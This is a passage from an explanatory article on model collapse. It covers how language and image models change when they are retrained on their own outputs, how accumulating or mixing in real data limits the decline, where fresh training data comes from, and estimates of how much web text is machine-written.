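Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Over the generations, the models wrote more text that the original model was very likely to produce, but also more text that it would hardly ever have produced. Because much of the output was repetitive, the researchers tried penalising repetition, and perplexity doubled.

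The models in this experiment, however, wrote their text with five-way beam search, which tracks the five most probable continuations at each step and returns the most likely complete one. Like a low temperature, this removes most rare continuations before training starts. The narrowing therefore comes from both copying errors and selection, and the published figures don't separate the two.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, varied how images were selected. They trained each generation of models from scratch on images from earlier generations, using StyleGAN2 for faces and a diffusion model for handwritten digits. They measured quality by how many generated images resembled real ones, and variety by how much of the range of real images the generated ones covered.

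With unbiased sampling, both quality and variety declined. Faint cross-hatching in the generated faces grew more visible with every generation, and the generated digits were illegible by the tenth. The researchers then drew samples from nearer the centre of the model's distribution, as many developers do to get better-looking images. Quality improved, but variety fell faster than before. The digits stayed readable, but the images of each digit converged towards a single form.

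For a bell curve, the bias setting λ multiplies the variance of the samples each round. At λ = 0.7, three rounds reduce the variance to 34% of its original value. Without this bias, refitting to samples of 100 takes about 100 rounds to lose that much. A team that picks the best-looking outputs each month could thus see quality scores rise while variety falls much faster than it would by chance.

### Larger language models

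Both papers used models that were small even in 2023, when the first versions appeared. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) repeated the loop with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have about 7 billion parameters each. They began with 50,000 passages of human-written text and ran ten generations, restarting from the original model each time. The model from each generation produced 50,000 new passages to train the next. They ran each condition with five random seeds.

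Researchers tracked 50 grammatical constructions in LLaMA-2's text. By the tenth generation, the most frequent quarter still had 88% of its original entropy, but the rarest quarter had only 32%. Constructions that depend on context, such as clefts ("It was Ann who called") and rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence patterns. Irregular verb forms in English declined by 43%, starting with the rare ones. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived all ten.

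The larger models evidently lost rare forms too, but much of the loss may come from the sampling settings. Guo and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.8 and cut off the least likely tokens with top-p at 0.95. Temperatures multiply across rounds, so if the models had copied perfectly, ten rounds at 0.8 would have matched one round at about 0.11. One of their controls also supports this explanation. When they discarded a random 30% of the passages in each generation, their measure of how consistently similar meanings received similar sentence patterns ended at 0.33, compared with 0.31 without the cut. However, a training set a tenth of the size sped up the changes, so sample size still mattered.

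Other recent results are milder. The traits that Roe and colleagues planted mostly persisted or faded. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (2026) analyses linear networks, which are much simpler than language models, and predicts that generations trained on generated data can settle on a stable, structured set of examples. This shows that the loop doesn't necessarily cause decline, but it doesn't show that language models avoid it.

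### Why the errors lean one way

Chance explains why variety shrinks, but not why "wrung" turns into "wringed" so much more often than the reverse. That difference requires a bias in the learner.

Psychologists have studied such leanings through iterated learning, in which each person in a chain learns from the output of the person before. Chazelle and Wang trace the idea to Frederic Bartlett, who used such chains in 1932 to expose hidden biases. In 2007 the cognitive scientists Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish worked out where a chain ends up if its learners are Bayesian. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible hypotheses, and revises them using the data.

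In a simple example, a series of shop clerks each learn the house style from a single email written by the previous clerk. A formal clerk opens with "Dear" 75% of the time and a chatty one 25% of the time, and both otherwise open with "Hi". Before reading the email, every clerk believes there is an 80% chance that the house style is formal. This rises to 92% if the email begins with "Dear" and falls to 57% if it begins with "Hi". The clerk then picks a style at random with these probabilities.

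Suppose the first clerk is chatty. The second clerk then has a 66% chance of being formal, the third 78%, and the fourth almost 80%. If the first clerk were formal, the chance would fall to 80% over the generations instead. The emails affect the early clerks, but the long-run chance depends only on the clerks' shared prior.

The prior stays put once the chain has reached it. If the style h of one clerk follows the prior P(h), and the emails d follow from that style, the style h′ of the next clerk has the probability

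```
Σ_d Σ_h P(h′|d) · P(d|h) · P(h) = Σ_d P(h′|d) · P(d) = P(h′)
```

The result holds only if all learners have the same prior, learn only from their predecessor, and choose a hypothesis in proportion to its probability after seeing the data. The chain must also be able to get from any hypothesis to any other over enough generations. If each clerk sees more emails, the chain still ends at 80% but takes longer to get there.

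The outcome depends heavily on how learners choose. Suppose every clerk adopts the more probable style. Formal is more probable after both "Dear" (92%) and "Hi" (57%), so every clerk from the second on is formal. An 80% leaning toward formal has become a certainty, even though no clerk started with a stronger preference than before.

For a restarted language model, the prior corresponds most naturally to the original model together with the way it learns. This would explain why many of the planted traits faded over the rounds, since the original models did not share them. It also fits the finding that traits persisted in larger training sets, where the examples outweigh the model's tendencies. In a continued loop, the weights change each round, so the learners no longer share a prior and the theorem does not directly apply. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning*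 describes learning among people with different biases as an open question.

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied the argument to language models. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, the proof assumes that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, works approximately like Bayesian inference. Under that assumption, repeated learning from a model's own output strengthens the biases in its prior at every step. The experiments also used in-context learning and did not change the model's weights.

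Fine-tuning may behave differently. In the LLaMA-2 experiment, the measure of consistent sentence patterns rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over the first three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Steady movement in one direction would not produce this rise and fall. Guo and colleagues say that nobody yet knows under what conditions fine-tuning approximates the kind of sampling the theorem requires. For a language model, the theory is a better guide to the likely direction of an error than to its size.

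Text may drift even while it stays fluent. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), which studies people and language models inventing an artificial language together, argues that repeated training slowly adapts the content to the preferences of models rather than people. If the assistant's successors learn one way of apologising more easily than the way customers prefer, the easier version may take over even though the text still reads fluently.

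### Political bias in GPT-2

*Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the GPT-2 experiment that Roe and colleagues cite. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested how the 2019 model continued political sentences, and found a right-leaning bias that grew over successive generations. They tried three remedies, which they call overfitting, preservation and accumulation, but the bias kept growing even where a remedy reduced model collapse.

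The researchers also found that different sets of neurons changed along with the collapse and the growing bias, which they take as a sign of separate mechanisms. This is suggestive at most, because neurons that change along with a bias need not cause it. But the behavioural result alone shows that a team can't rule out a change in political slant by checking that its model still writes varied, sensible text.

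*How Machine Learning Models Amplify Bias During Training*, from the same project, describes a simulation that helps locate the cause. The simulation repeatedly fitted a curve to samples from a symmetric distribution between 0 and 1. With plain maximum likelihood, the curve showed no growing bias over ten generations. The bias grew only after the researchers added a biased pre-trained distribution and weighted the learning. As with the clerks, random errors alone don't push a whole series of runs to the same side, but a shared bias can.

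The newer models that Roe and colleagues tested showed much weaker effects under SFT and document training, but the two studies differ in more than the age of the models. Wang, Wu and colleagues followed a political leaning through text continuations, whereas Roe and colleagues restarted from a model that lacked the planted traits. On the Bayesian account, a restarted loop should weaken a planted trait but strengthen a leaning that the original model already has. If this explains the difference, larger and newer models offer less protection than the comparison suggests. One test would be to follow a mild political leaning that Qwen3 or Llama 3 already has through the same rounds.

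## How much real data stops the decline

Copying errors did the most damage in the loops where each generation trained only on text from the one before. The shop can instead keep its original human-written answers in the training set, keep everything the assistant has ever written alongside them, or ask staff for some new answers each month. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, group the remedies that don't involve filtering similarly, into retaining or accumulating real data and mixing in fresh real data at a well-chosen weight. Here, "real" data is drawn from the distribution the model is supposed to match, and "synthetic" data is generated by a model.

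We can compare these options using the bell curve of answer lengths, which has an average of 120 words and a standard deviation of 30. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the standard deviation stays at 30 and the model only has to learn the average. A model that learns the average from 100 real answers has an expected squared error of 900/100 = 9, so it typically misses by about 3 words. We'll call a squared error of 9 one unit.

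### Replacing or accumulating everything

If the team replaces the set every round, each new batch of 100 answers adds a random error to the model's earlier errors. The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up. The expected squared error is 5 units after five fits, counting the first one on real data, and 100 units after 100 fits, which corresponds to a typical miss of 30 words.

Accumulating changes the sum. After n − 1 fits, the pool of old answers averages m_{n−1}, because that is what the latest model learned from it. The model then writes a new batch that averages m_{n−1} + e_n, where e_n is the random sampling error. The next fit uses the old and new answers together:

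```
m_n = [ (n − 1) · m_{n−1} + (m_{n−1} + e_n) ] / n
    = m_{n−1} + e_n / n
```

The new error is weighted by only 1/n, so its square is weighted by 1/n². The total is therefore 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which is about 1.46 units after five fits and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved this for linear regression, in which a model learns d weights that turn an input into a predicted number. With T examples per round and noise of variance σ², the two errors are

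```
replacing:     σ²d / (T − d − 1) · n
accumulating:  σ²d / (T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)
```

The accumulating team also trains on more data, but that explains only part of the difference. If the replacing team discards its old answers and draws as many new ones from the latest model as the accumulated pool contains, its error is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... units, which reaches 2.3 after five fits and grows slowly without limit. To do as well as accumulation, the replacing team would need 100 answers, then 400, then 900, the same schedule that preserved the bell curve's variance in the previous section.

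Accumulation also protects the variance. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, derived the long-run average for a bell curve refitted to all past samples. With n samples per round, the share of the original variance that survives is

```
sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)
```

For n = 100 this is 98.4%. The remaining 1.6% is error in the mean, and 1.6% of 900 is again about 1.64 units. As the previous section showed, an average can hide shrinkage in individual runs, but the fitted variances in their simulations levelled off too.

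All of this assumes that the errors are random. Suppose instead that something in the pipeline makes the answers in every new batch one word longer, on average, than those of the model that generated them. After 100 fits, replacement has made the answers 99 words longer. Accumulation has made them only 4.2 words longer, because the nth batch is only 1/n of the data and so adds only 1/n of a word to the average. But the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... has no upper limit, so accumulation slows a consistent bias without stopping it. This may partly explain why accumulating data did not stop the political bias from growing in the GPT-2 experiment.

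*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also considers replacement, using a biased estimator whose bias shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The error stays under control if the training set grows slightly faster than the square of the round number, but growth proportional to the round number to the power of 1.5 is too slow.

### What happened to language models

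Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new set of stories as large as the original, and the next model started from newly initialised weights. They measured the loss, the average negative log-probability of each token in held-out stories, so lower is better.

| Fit | GPT-2, 9 million parameters | Llama 2, 126 million parameters |
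|---|---|---|
| First | 1.82 | 1.71 |
| Fourth, accumulating | 1.74 | 1.59 |
| Fourth, replacing | 2.39 | 2.23 |
| Tenth, replacing | 2.91 | not run |

When the synthetic set was enlarged to match the accumulated pool, the small GPT-2 model had a loss of 2.18 at the fourth fit. This was between the losses for the two main conditions, as the regression formulas predict. Sampling at temperature 0.3 made replacement far worse, with a loss of 9.85 by the tenth fit, while the accumulating model's loss was still 1.75 at the fourth fit.

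The drop from 1.82 to 1.74 probably shouldn't be read as a benefit of synthetic data, because the accumulating models had larger datasets and so took more training steps. In a side experiment with a fifth of the stories, accumulation lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28 by the fourth fit, but three passes through the real stories lowered it to 1.99, so the first model had not yet learned all it could from its data. The "real" stories also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment began with text that is simpler and more regular than most human writing.

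Accumulation worked less well for image models. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, an older type of image generator, on photographs of faces, the error rose even with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in gender but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. Less common features can evidently disappear even when the average error stays low.

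They also mention an earlier image experiment in which the model seemed to collapse even though data accumulated, but only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as all the data gathered so far. New synthetic data then makes up two thirds of the training set each round. Random errors would still shrink because the batches keep getting bigger, but a consistent bias would carry over almost undiluted from one round to the next.

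Kazdan and colleagues tested the kind of training the shop uses. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, a set of about 12,500 instruction-following examples, and ran the loop for ten fits. Replacement steadily raised the loss on real answers, while accumulation kept it stable. By the tenth fit, an accumulating model trains on about 125,000 examples, a tenth of them real.

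### A fixed training budget

Training on a dataset that grows every month takes more compute each time, so Kazdan and colleagues tried a compromise in which the pool keeps growing but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. For the Gemma 2 models, the tenth sample would contain about 12,500 examples, of which only about 1,250 would be real.

The loss on real data ended up between the losses for replacement and accumulation, and usually levelled off. This pattern held in five settings, including fine-tuning Gemma 2 and pre-training on TinyStories. The answer-length example shows why. Each round now adds two random errors, one from learning from a sample instead of the whole pool and another from writing a new batch. Both errors reach later models only through that batch, which makes up a shrinking share of the pool. The error reaches 2.4 units after five fits and levels off at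 about 2.9.

The budget therefore lowers accuracy somewhat, but it does not make the error grow without limit again. The share of real data in each sample still falls towards zero, so the protection against a consistent bias is no better than under ordinary accumulation.

### Keeping old real data or adding new

The shop could instead keep its 100 original answers permanently and replace only the synthetic ones each round, with 100 from the latest model. Half the data is then real, so each fit halves the previous model's difference from the real answers' average, and the error settles at 1.33 units.

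With fresh real data, staff write 100 new answers each round, and the team combines them with 100 from the latest model. The real answers have random errors too, but these differ from round to round and partly cancel out. The error falls to 0.67 units.

| Training set in each round after the first | 5 fits | 100 fits | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 new synthetic answers | 5.0 | 100 | None |
| A growing set from the latest model | 2.3 | 5.2 | None |
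| Everything so far | 1.46 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
| 100 drawn from everything so far | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| The original 100 real, 100 new synthetic | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 100 new real, 100 new synthetic | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| All real answers so far, 100 new each round | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 |

Without new real data, no row gets below 1, the error the shop had before it started the loop. A bounded error means only that the model stops getting worse, and a team that just wanted to preserve what the model knew about answer length could have left the model as it was. The last row shows that if staff are writing new answers anyway, keeping all of them and leaving out the synthetic ones works best by a wide margin.

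Real data also limit a steady lean if they make up a constant share of the training set. A lean of one word per round settles at one word in total when half the answers are real, and at nine words when a tenth are. The share of real answers matters most for a lean, while their number matters most for random errors in a loop with fresh data.

The decline is harder to stop with real images and text than with an average. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of real images only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite a proof by Bertrand and colleagues that a loop with a constant share of real data can remain stable if the first model is good enough and the real share is large enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise reports that a poor starting model or very little real data can make the loop collapse, and adds that the safe share of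 synthetic data depends on the task.

### Eight meanings of collapse

A graph by Alemohammad and colleagues shows an image generator's error doubling by the fifth fit and then levelling off as real and synthetic images accumulate. They interpreted this as model collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues later interpreted it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace the disagreement to definitions. Alemohammad and colleagues implicitly counted any increase in error as collapse, while the other team required the error to grow without limit. Across 28 papers, Schaeffer and colleagues found eight meanings of the term:

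- a catastrophic rise in error on real data
- any rise in that error
- an error that grows without limit
- variance that shrinks towards zero
- a change in how much additional data helps
- the loss or blurring together of whole groups of examples
- the loss of rare examples
- the appearance of examples that the real distribution would not produce

These can be distinct even within one experiment. When the bell curve is refitted to its own samples, its variance shrinks, but its growing distance from the original comes entirely from the wandering mean. Schaeffer and colleagues read the published graph from Shumailov and colleagues' language-model experiment as showing an error that rises and then settles between 12.5% and 50% above its starting point. They count this as collapse because the models began to write text that the original would never have written, not because the error grew without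 limit or rare cases were lost.

Schaeffer and Kazdan also worked on the accumulation experiments, so they are not neutral. They argue more broadly that the most alarming predictions rest on the unrealistic assumption that developers throw away all earlier data. This objection is fair for pre-training on the web, since nobody deletes the old web when a new model comes out. It is weaker for fine-tuning, where a team can easily train on this month's answers without including last month's. Schaeffer and Kazdan do treat the loss of rare cases as a real threat.

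### Can one percent of synthetic data be too much?

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, that even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The paper's theorem covers any fixed share of synthetic data, including 0.1%.

They studied a single training run on mixed data, again with linear regression. Some of the examples follow a slightly wrong rule, and c² measures how far its answers are from the right ones. If p is the synthetic share and n the total number of examples, the error is approximately

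```
σ²d/n + p²c²
```

More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error eventually reaches a floor. The floor is c²/10,000 when 1% of the data is synthetic, and c²/1,000,000 when 0.1% is. If σ² and c² are equal, the sampling error falls to the level of the floor only at 10,000 examples per weight for the 1% share, and at a million per weight for the 0.1% share. The floor exists at any synthetic share, but at a small share it may be too low to matter in practice.

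Dohmatob and colleagues saw the predicted plateau in small networks trained on images of handwritten digits. In a test with GPT-2 models and children's stories, moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data. The researchers expected an eventual plateau or much weaker gains, but observed only the slowdown.

This is consistent with the accumulation results. As an accumulating team adds synthetic answers, its dataset grows without limit, but its error never falls below one unit. The loop has avoided collapse if collapse means unbounded error, but not if it means that more data stops helping.

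Dohmatob and colleagues also analysed a loop with real data in every round. With a synthetic share p, the long-run error is

```
(σ²d/n) / (1 − p²)
```

The error again falls in proportion to the amount of data, so the floor disappears. With equal shares of real and generated data, this formula gives the error of 0.67 units in the table, compared with 1 unit for that round's real answers alone. Yet in their five-round experiment, the loop consistently did worse than training on the real half alone. One possible explanation is that the same real examples were reused each round, since the calculation for fixed real data gives 1.33 units, which is worse than 1. They conclude that most of the benefit came from the real data.

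### Can one real example be enough?

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) shows that a single real data point can prevent collapse, no matter how much synthetic data is in the training set. This seems to contradict *Strong Model Collapse*. The paper was published in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026, with Giovanni di Sarra as a fourth author, and Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* presented the result as a possible remedy for language models.

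The proof covers exponential families, which are relatively simple distributions such as the bell curve and the coin flip. Collapse here means that the model ends up in a state without variety and can't leave it. The one real data point must be new in every round, so the loop keeps receiving a small amount of fresh data.

Take an assistant that should open 60% of its replies with "Thanks" and 40% with "Sorry". With m new real replies per round, the theory gives a stable long-run distribution for the share of "Thanks", in which the probability of a setting θ is proportional to

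```
exp( −2m · KL(q‖θ) )
```

Here q is the real distribution. When the assistant chooses between two openings, the share of replies that say "Thanks" averages 60%, with a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / (2m + 1), where m is the number of real replies per round. With one real reply per round, the standard deviation is 28 percentage points. The assistant avoids permanent collapse, but at a given time it might easily say "Thanks" in 35% of its replies or in 85%. With 100 real replies per round, the standard deviation falls to 3.5 points.

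This agrees with the formula from *Strong Model Collapse*. When nearly all the data are synthetic, 1 − p² is close to twice the real share, and the error becomes σ²d/(2m). So one new real data point per round gives about the same accuracy as a one-off estimate from two real points. The two papers' results appear to conflict because one concerns whether the model retains any variety at all and the other concerns whether it keeps getting more accurate.

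| | Training data | What counts as collapse | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Real data once, then a growing pool | Error grows without limit | Replacing all data |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | One run on a fixed mix | More data stops helping | Training on real data only |
| Jangjoo and colleagues | Mostly synthetic, at least one new real point per round | Variety disappears for good | Synthetic data only |

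One real point per round still matters as the number of synthetic points approaches infinity, because a larger synthetic sample slows the random drift as well as the correction. With 100,000 synthetic replies per round, both take on the order of 100,000 rounds. But one real answer per round would do little against a consistent bias. If the replies in each batch averaged a hundredth of a word longer than the data the model had just trained on, the average would eventually be about 1,000 words too long before the real answers balanced the bias.

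Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks operate in a very different regime. According to Scientific Frontline's *Stopping AI Model Collapse and Data Cannibalism* (2026), the published version of their paper also reports a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and the group hopes to test larger models next.

### The best weight for real data

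A team that adds fresh real data each round can also choose how much weight to give it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He et al., 2025) calculates the weight that gives the smallest long-run error. For equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the real data's weight is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, about 0.618, and the synthetic data's is about 0.382.

The shop's example is enough to derive it. Let w be the weight on 100 new real answers and V the long-run error. The real answers contribute an error of 1 unit. The synthetic ones contribute V from the previous model plus 1 unit from sampling. Weights count squared, so

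```
V = w² + (1 − w)² · (V + 1)

V = [ w² + (1 − w)² ] / [ 1 − (1 − w)² ]
```

The error is smallest when the weight on real data, w, satisfies w² + w = 1, which gives w = 0.618. The error at that weight is also 0.618 units, compared with 0.67 for equal weights. Any weight on real data between a third and 1 gives a smaller error than using the new real answers alone. At a weight of a tenth, the error is 4.3 units.

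Synthetic answers help here because they carry information from the real answers of earlier rounds, which this team has thrown away. If it had kept them, five rounds of real answers would have brought the error down to 0.2 units. The golden ratio is the best weight for a team that doesn't have its old data, perhaps for legal reasons or because nobody saved it.

*Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) extends the result to regression models with more adjustable weights than examples. With one common fitting method, the best weight on real data is again 0.618, and in every setting the paper studies, real data should get at least half the weight. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the best weight on synthetic data instead approaches zero when real data are plentiful. The synthetic data in that paper follow a rule whose error does not change as the dataset grows, whereas in He and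 colleagues' loop, a larger real sample also makes the next synthetic sample more accurate.

For language models, the closest thing to a measured ratio comes from a single-round experiment by Kazdan and colleagues. They fine-tuned the smallest Gemma 2 model on HelpSteer2, used it to generate new answers, and trained further models on different mixes of the real and generated answers. With 1,024 or fewer real examples, adding some synthetic ones helped, and the best number of synthetic examples was also around 1,024. With more real examples, synthetic data almost always hurt, and removing all of it sometimes helped more than doubling the real data.

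The number of real examples alone explained 59% of the variation in loss, and their share of the training data explained 34%. We would expect both to matter if the synthetic answers contain random errors as well as a consistent bias. But the model that wrote those answers had apparently trained on the full set of real examples. A team with only 500 real answers could not produce synthetic data of that quality, so the benefit for small datasets may be overstated.

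*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) likewise finds that teams must choose the amount of synthetic data carefully even when they also train on real data. Its theory uses a simple statistical model of language, though, and none of these papers gives a mixing ratio for a commercial language model. The right mix depends on how good the synthetic answers are, whether their errors tend in the same direction, and how many real examples the team has. To find the right mix for its own assistant, the shop would have to train a model on each of several mixes and score each model on real answers kept out of the loop.

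## Where new examples come from

The shop's assistant can't learn the new 14-day returns period from a closed loop, so the information has to come from outside. The shop could pay people to write answers, learn from its customers, collect text from the web, try the assistant's answers on a test system, copy another model or let the assistant set itself exercises. These sources supply very different information. For example, a customer's complaint about a refund reveals a fact about the shop, but running a program shows only what that program does.

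Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) separates shortages of quantity (more examples of a familiar kind), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) and coverage (knowledge or skills missing from the data altogether). With 200,000 answers a month, the shop has enough quantity. If it starts selling tents, it will be short of coverage, which another 200,000 answers about shoes won't provide.

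### People paid to write and demonstrate

The 2,000 staff corrections are commissioned writing on a small scale. A member of staff reads the question, looks up the order and the current policy, and writes the answer the assistant should have given, and then a colleague checks it. The finished example contains the policy, the facts of the case and a judgement about tone, all of which come from outside the feedback loop.

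Correcting 2,000 answers at six minutes each takes 200 hours. Rewriting all 200,000 would take 20,000 hours a month, the work of about 125 full-time staff, which is why companies increasingly buy a few expert examples instead of many ordinary ones. Forethought mentions a reported OpenAI project, "Project Mercury", that paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training demonstrations. It also notes that data-labelling companies such as Scale AI have moved from crowdsourcing towards credentialed experts.

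An expert demonstration records how an expert does a task as well as the result. The developer sets the task, and the expert carries it out while software records each step. After another expert reviews the demonstration, the team turns the record into training examples. A banker's finished spreadsheet, for example, shows which formula she chose, but not the order in which she built the financial model or which figures she checked first.

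The supply of human-written examples depends on how many experts there are and what their time costs. It is also limited because people can't easily demonstrate skills that nobody has. Model output gets into the data when writers ask a chatbot to write for them.

### Conversations with users

A conversation mixes new text with text the model generated. The customer writes the question and any follow-up, such as "the voucher still doesn't work", and the assistant writes the rest. If the shop trains on the assistant's replies without using what customers said next, the model is again copying its own outputs. To get something new, the team has to remove personal details, find where the customer's reply shows that an answer succeeded or failed, and then keep, correct or reject that answer.

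According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* lists training as on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, and off by default for Business, Enterprise, Edu and the API, which lets other companies' software use the models. Opting out affects only new conversations. OpenAI also excludes temporary chats for as long as they remain temporary.

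*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media on 14 September 2026, describes how OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, and sometimes whole conversations. Each contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises a set of model-written replies. The ratings run from one to seven, according to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. One aim of the instructions is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic.

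The reviewers don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier requests, which can include where the user lives. OpenAI filters personal information out of conversations but acknowledges that the filter misses some. Cox saw prompts in which users had asked ChatGPT not to share the contents. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* reports that Anthropic limits this review to users who have switched on a setting to help improve its models.

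The model still writes the replies under review, so the outside information in the retraining loop comes from the users' prompts and the contractors' judgements. A rating on a seven-point scale carries at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, far less than a written correction. The ratings are also a poor measure of factual accuracy. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* notes that reviewers don't grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and that one of them found the changing guidelines often contradictory. A contractor could easily give a seven to a warm, clear answer that states the wrong returns period.

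Conversations arrive quickly and in large numbers, but they cover only the subjects that users raise. OpenAI's defaults also skew the supply towards individual consumers over businesses. Prompts can bring in more model-written text, for instance when a customer pastes in a complaint that another chatbot wrote.

### New web text and licensed archives

New web pages contain facts that nobody in the loop has supplied, such as product changes, court rulings and reviews. The team downloads pages, strips out menus and advertising, removes duplicates and discards poor text. It must then turn the remaining text into prompts and answers for fine-tuning.

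Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, turned user-generated content into preference data. Suppose a customer writes in a review that a pair of boots runs a size small. A language model writes a question that the review would answer, perhaps "Should I order my usual size?", and checks that the review contains enough information to answer it. The model in training then writes several answers, and a reward model scores them using the review as a reference. The best and worst answers become a DPO pair. The review is never used as a training answer, so its information reaches the model only through the choice between two of the model's own answers.

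The team used 60,000 texts to train Mistral-7B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own, the model's win rate, adjusted for answer length, rose from 17.1% to 35.9%. DPO with 60,000 ready-made prompts and no reference text reached 26.6%. When the starting model had only been through SFT, the advantage over ready-made prompts was 2 points. The model improved generally, but not in mathematics, programming or summarisation, probably partly because people write fewer texts of these kinds.

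Licensed archives supply text that crawlers can't reach or aren't allowed to use. Reuters (2024), in *Reddit in AI content licensing deal with Google*, reported that access to Reddit's posts cost about $60 million a year. Archived text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contains almost no chatbot writing, but it also lacks recent information, such as last month's change to a returns policy.

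### Counting machine-written pages

Published estimates of AI text on the web range from 2.5% to 78%, largely because they count different things. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (Law, 2025) used a detector built by Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, on 900,000 English pages, one per domain, that the company's crawler had newly found in April 2025. The 74% figure includes any page with some AI text. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) instead sampled pages by the month in which the Internet Archive first saved them, and tested the longest English paragraph of each.

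*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web in the Common Crawl archive. Each snapshot includes old pages as well as new ones. A fourth count, by the search-marketing firm Graphite, covered only articles, from 65,000 web addresses. Axios reported the results in *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

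| Count | Pages | Counted as AI text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | New, April 2025 | The whole page | 2.5% |
| Law | New, April 2025 | Any part of the page | 74.2% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New, by mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35% |
| Graphite, in Axios | New articles, 2025 | AI-generated | About half |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Old and new, July 2026 | Significant signs of AI | 10% |
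| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Significant signs of AI | 35% |

Most of the 74.2% are mixed pages, which make up 71.7% of Law's sample. He also breaks these down by the amount of AI text, but it is unclear whether his percentages are of all pages or only of mixed ones. Pages that were more than 40% machine-written made up 39% of the sample in the first case and 28% in the second. Both figures are close to the 35% that Dolezal and colleagues found for the same period, so the two counts differ much less than their headline figures do.

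The two 35% figures match partly by accident. Dolezal and colleagues estimated the share among pages new in mid-2025. The later figure covers pages from late 2022 onwards, including many from before AI writing became common, so the share among pages new in 2026 is probably higher. But Pew Research Center, where Bestvater and colleagues work, notes that only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date and that these aren't a random subset. The later figure is therefore based on at most about 1,500 pages from the July snapshot.

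Detectors are accurate enough to show the rise in machine-written text but unreliable for a single page. Dolezal and colleagues tested four detectors and chose Pangram v3, which made no errors on texts longer than 50 words. But they used only 20 human-written and 20 machine-written texts for each range of lengths, and a detector with a 10% error rate would still have a 12% chance of getting all 20 texts of one kind right. Pew Research Center used an open version of Pangram, which flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, probably in error.

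As a check, it also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. Most pages show no signs of AI, so much of this agreement would be expected by chance. The published kappa score, which corrects for chance, was 0.61. If both detectors flagged equally many pages, these figures imply that only about 63% of the pages flagged by one were also flagged by the other. Both studies used detectors from the same company, so the agreement between their results does little to rule out mistakes that those detectors share.

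Law publishes no error rate for the Ahrefs detector and acknowledges that such tools struggle with partly machine-written text, the category behind his headline. Ahrefs' *Everything Your Boss Wants to Know About AI Search* (2025) uses the same detector and gives a share of 78.4% for January 2025. AI writing is unlikely to have declined by April, so a difference of a few points between such counts means little.

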